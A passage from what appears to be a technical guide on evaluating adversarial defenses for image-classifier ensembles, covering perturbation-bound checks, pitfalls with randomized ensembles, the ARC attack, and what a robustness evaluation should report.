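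Fort was right that the near-zero result was invalid, but the corrected results still don't support the defense's original claims. The 11% accuracy is far below the 62% that AutoAttack had left on the same model. Fort's figure of just over 20% is less than half of the 46% originally reported for a comparable single model on CIFAR-100. Fort's figure is also an upper bound, and the note doesn't give the settings of the attack that produced it.

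Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the classifier. In a lecture, Fort showed the audience attacked pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible classes. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", the same wrong answers the defense gave. If a change within ε alters what people see, the original label may no longer be a fair standard. But two pictures and a restricted choice of answers don't show how common this is. To find out, researchers would have to show people a random sample of successful attacks with the full list of classes.

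The simplest protection against oversized changes is to save every adversarial example to disk and check it with a separate script, as the attackers did after the error. The script should reload the original pictures and share no code with the attack. It should check that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, that all values lie between 0 and 1, and that the real defense, not the substitute used for gradients, misclassifies the example.

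Saving a picture as an ordinary image file can also push a change slightly over the limit. These files store brightness in 256 steps, so saving rounds a change of 0.031 (7.9 steps) up to 8 steps, or 0.0314. The evaluator should therefore save exact values, or round the pictures before checking them and discard any that exceed the limit.

### Defenses that choose at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each prediction, and others add random noise to the picture. For these ensembles, the usual rule that a run succeeds if any step produces a wrong prediction is misleading. Suppose a defense misclassifies a certain picture 5% of the time, depending on the random draw. If an attack checks the prediction at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, even if the attack never makes the picture harder to classify.

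Testing each candidate several times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an attack produces 45 candidates, one for each of nine targets and five starts, and each fools the defense on 20% of draws. If the evaluator tests each candidate on ten draws, there is a 78% chance that at least one will fool the defense on half of its draws or more. Choosing the best candidate selects for luck as well as strength. The evaluator should therefore save the chosen picture and measure accuracy on fresh draws that played no part in choosing it. (If a real attacker could submit the same picture again and again, one lucky success might be enough, but that is a different threat and the evaluation should say so.)

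Randomness can also hide weaknesses. Boytsov and colleagues combined three networks, each with its own denoising front end, and picked one at random for every prediction and every gradient:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | One network with a front end | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, five restarts | 88% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from scores | 5% | 64% |
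| PGD that skips the front end | 0% | 3% |

Square Attack exposed the masking in the single network but largely failed against the random ensemble. It keeps a change if the score improves, but with the ensemble the score also changes whenever the defense switches members. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end, accuracy was 90.8% under an expanded AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

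Even without front ends, a random ensemble can look more robust under PGD than it is. When all three members had the same architecture and ordinary training, PGD reduced accuracy to nearly zero because perturbations made for one member also fooled the others. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three adversarially trained members with different architectures. PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy only to 64%, although it reduced the members' accuracy to an average of 30% when it attacked them one at a time. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over many draws, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

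### When the average loss points the wrong way

Averaging the loss over all members gets rid of the random jumps, but an attack on that average can still miss adversarial examples. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove this for ensembles of linear classifiers. Take two members that the defense picks equally often, and an input with two values that may change by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −1 and +1. Each member is right when its score is above zero:

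$$s_1 = 2 + 2\delta_1 - 0.2\,\delta_2, \qquad s_2 = 2 - 0.2\,\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$$

These are the results at three corners of the allowed region:

| | δ = (−1, −1) | δ = (−1, +1) | δ = (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of member 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| Score of member 2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Expected accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The average loss is highest at (−1, −1), where both members are close to misclassifying the input but still classify it correctly. PGD from the original input converges there, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust, although fooling either member alone would halve the expected accuracy. A few random starts lead to one of the other two corners, but an attack that keeps the restart with the highest loss, as many implementations do, discards those successes. The attack should keep the restart with the lowest expected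 accuracy instead.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack works on the ensemble's members one at a time, starting with those the defense picks most often. For each member, it estimates which class boundary is nearest by dividing each score gap by the size of the gradient, as MALT does. It then adds a change toward that boundary large enough to fool the member, scales the total change back to the limit, and keeps the result only if expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear two-class members that all classify the original input correctly, ARC provably finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure in small steps and has no such guarantee.

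The two-member design by Pinot and colleagues picks between an adversarially trained network and a second one trained on examples that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, it kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone kept 45.7% under PGD, so adding the second network seems to have weakened the defense. Restarts didn't help PGD. Accuracy was 62.8% with one random start and 62.95% when the attack ran from ten and kept the result with the highest loss.

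A random choice among three networks trained with a diversity method called DVERGE kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD and 14.9% under ARC. Each network resisted about 87% of the examples made for the others but none of those made for itself. An attack on the average does worst in this situation, and fooling one member at a time works better.

ARC also chooses among target classes, but separately for each member. On CIFAR-100, searching four candidate classes instead of all 99 made ARC about 14 times faster without weakening it. A multi-targeted attack on the average would push every member toward the same class. This is unnecessary against a random ensemble, because the attacker gains if any member is wrong, whatever class it predicts.

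### What an evaluation should state

A list of attack names isn't enough to judge a result. The revised text of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist by Carlini and colleagues item by item. Under "adaptive attacks" it includes PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, both general-purpose methods, alongside one designed for its own model. For convergence it points to a plot, which readers can inspect for themselves. An evaluation of an ensemble should give enough detail for readers to do the same with every choice that affects the result:

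- Which wrong classes the attack targeted, how the evaluator ranked them if it didn't try them all, and whether reaching a different wrong class counted as success.
- How many starts each target had, how the attack drew them, and whether it chose among them by loss or by accuracy.
- The number and size of the steps, with loss curves for the surviving pictures.
- The exact loss, including how it merges the members' outputs and any substitute for the defense's own rule.
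- The rule for success: whether any step or only the last one counts, how the evaluator combined the runs for each picture, and whether a separate script confirmed that the saved examples stay within ε. For a random defense, this includes the number of fresh draws.
- How many pictures the evaluator tested and how they were chosen, with a margin of error. At 72% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 8 points for 128 pictures and 3 points for 1,000.
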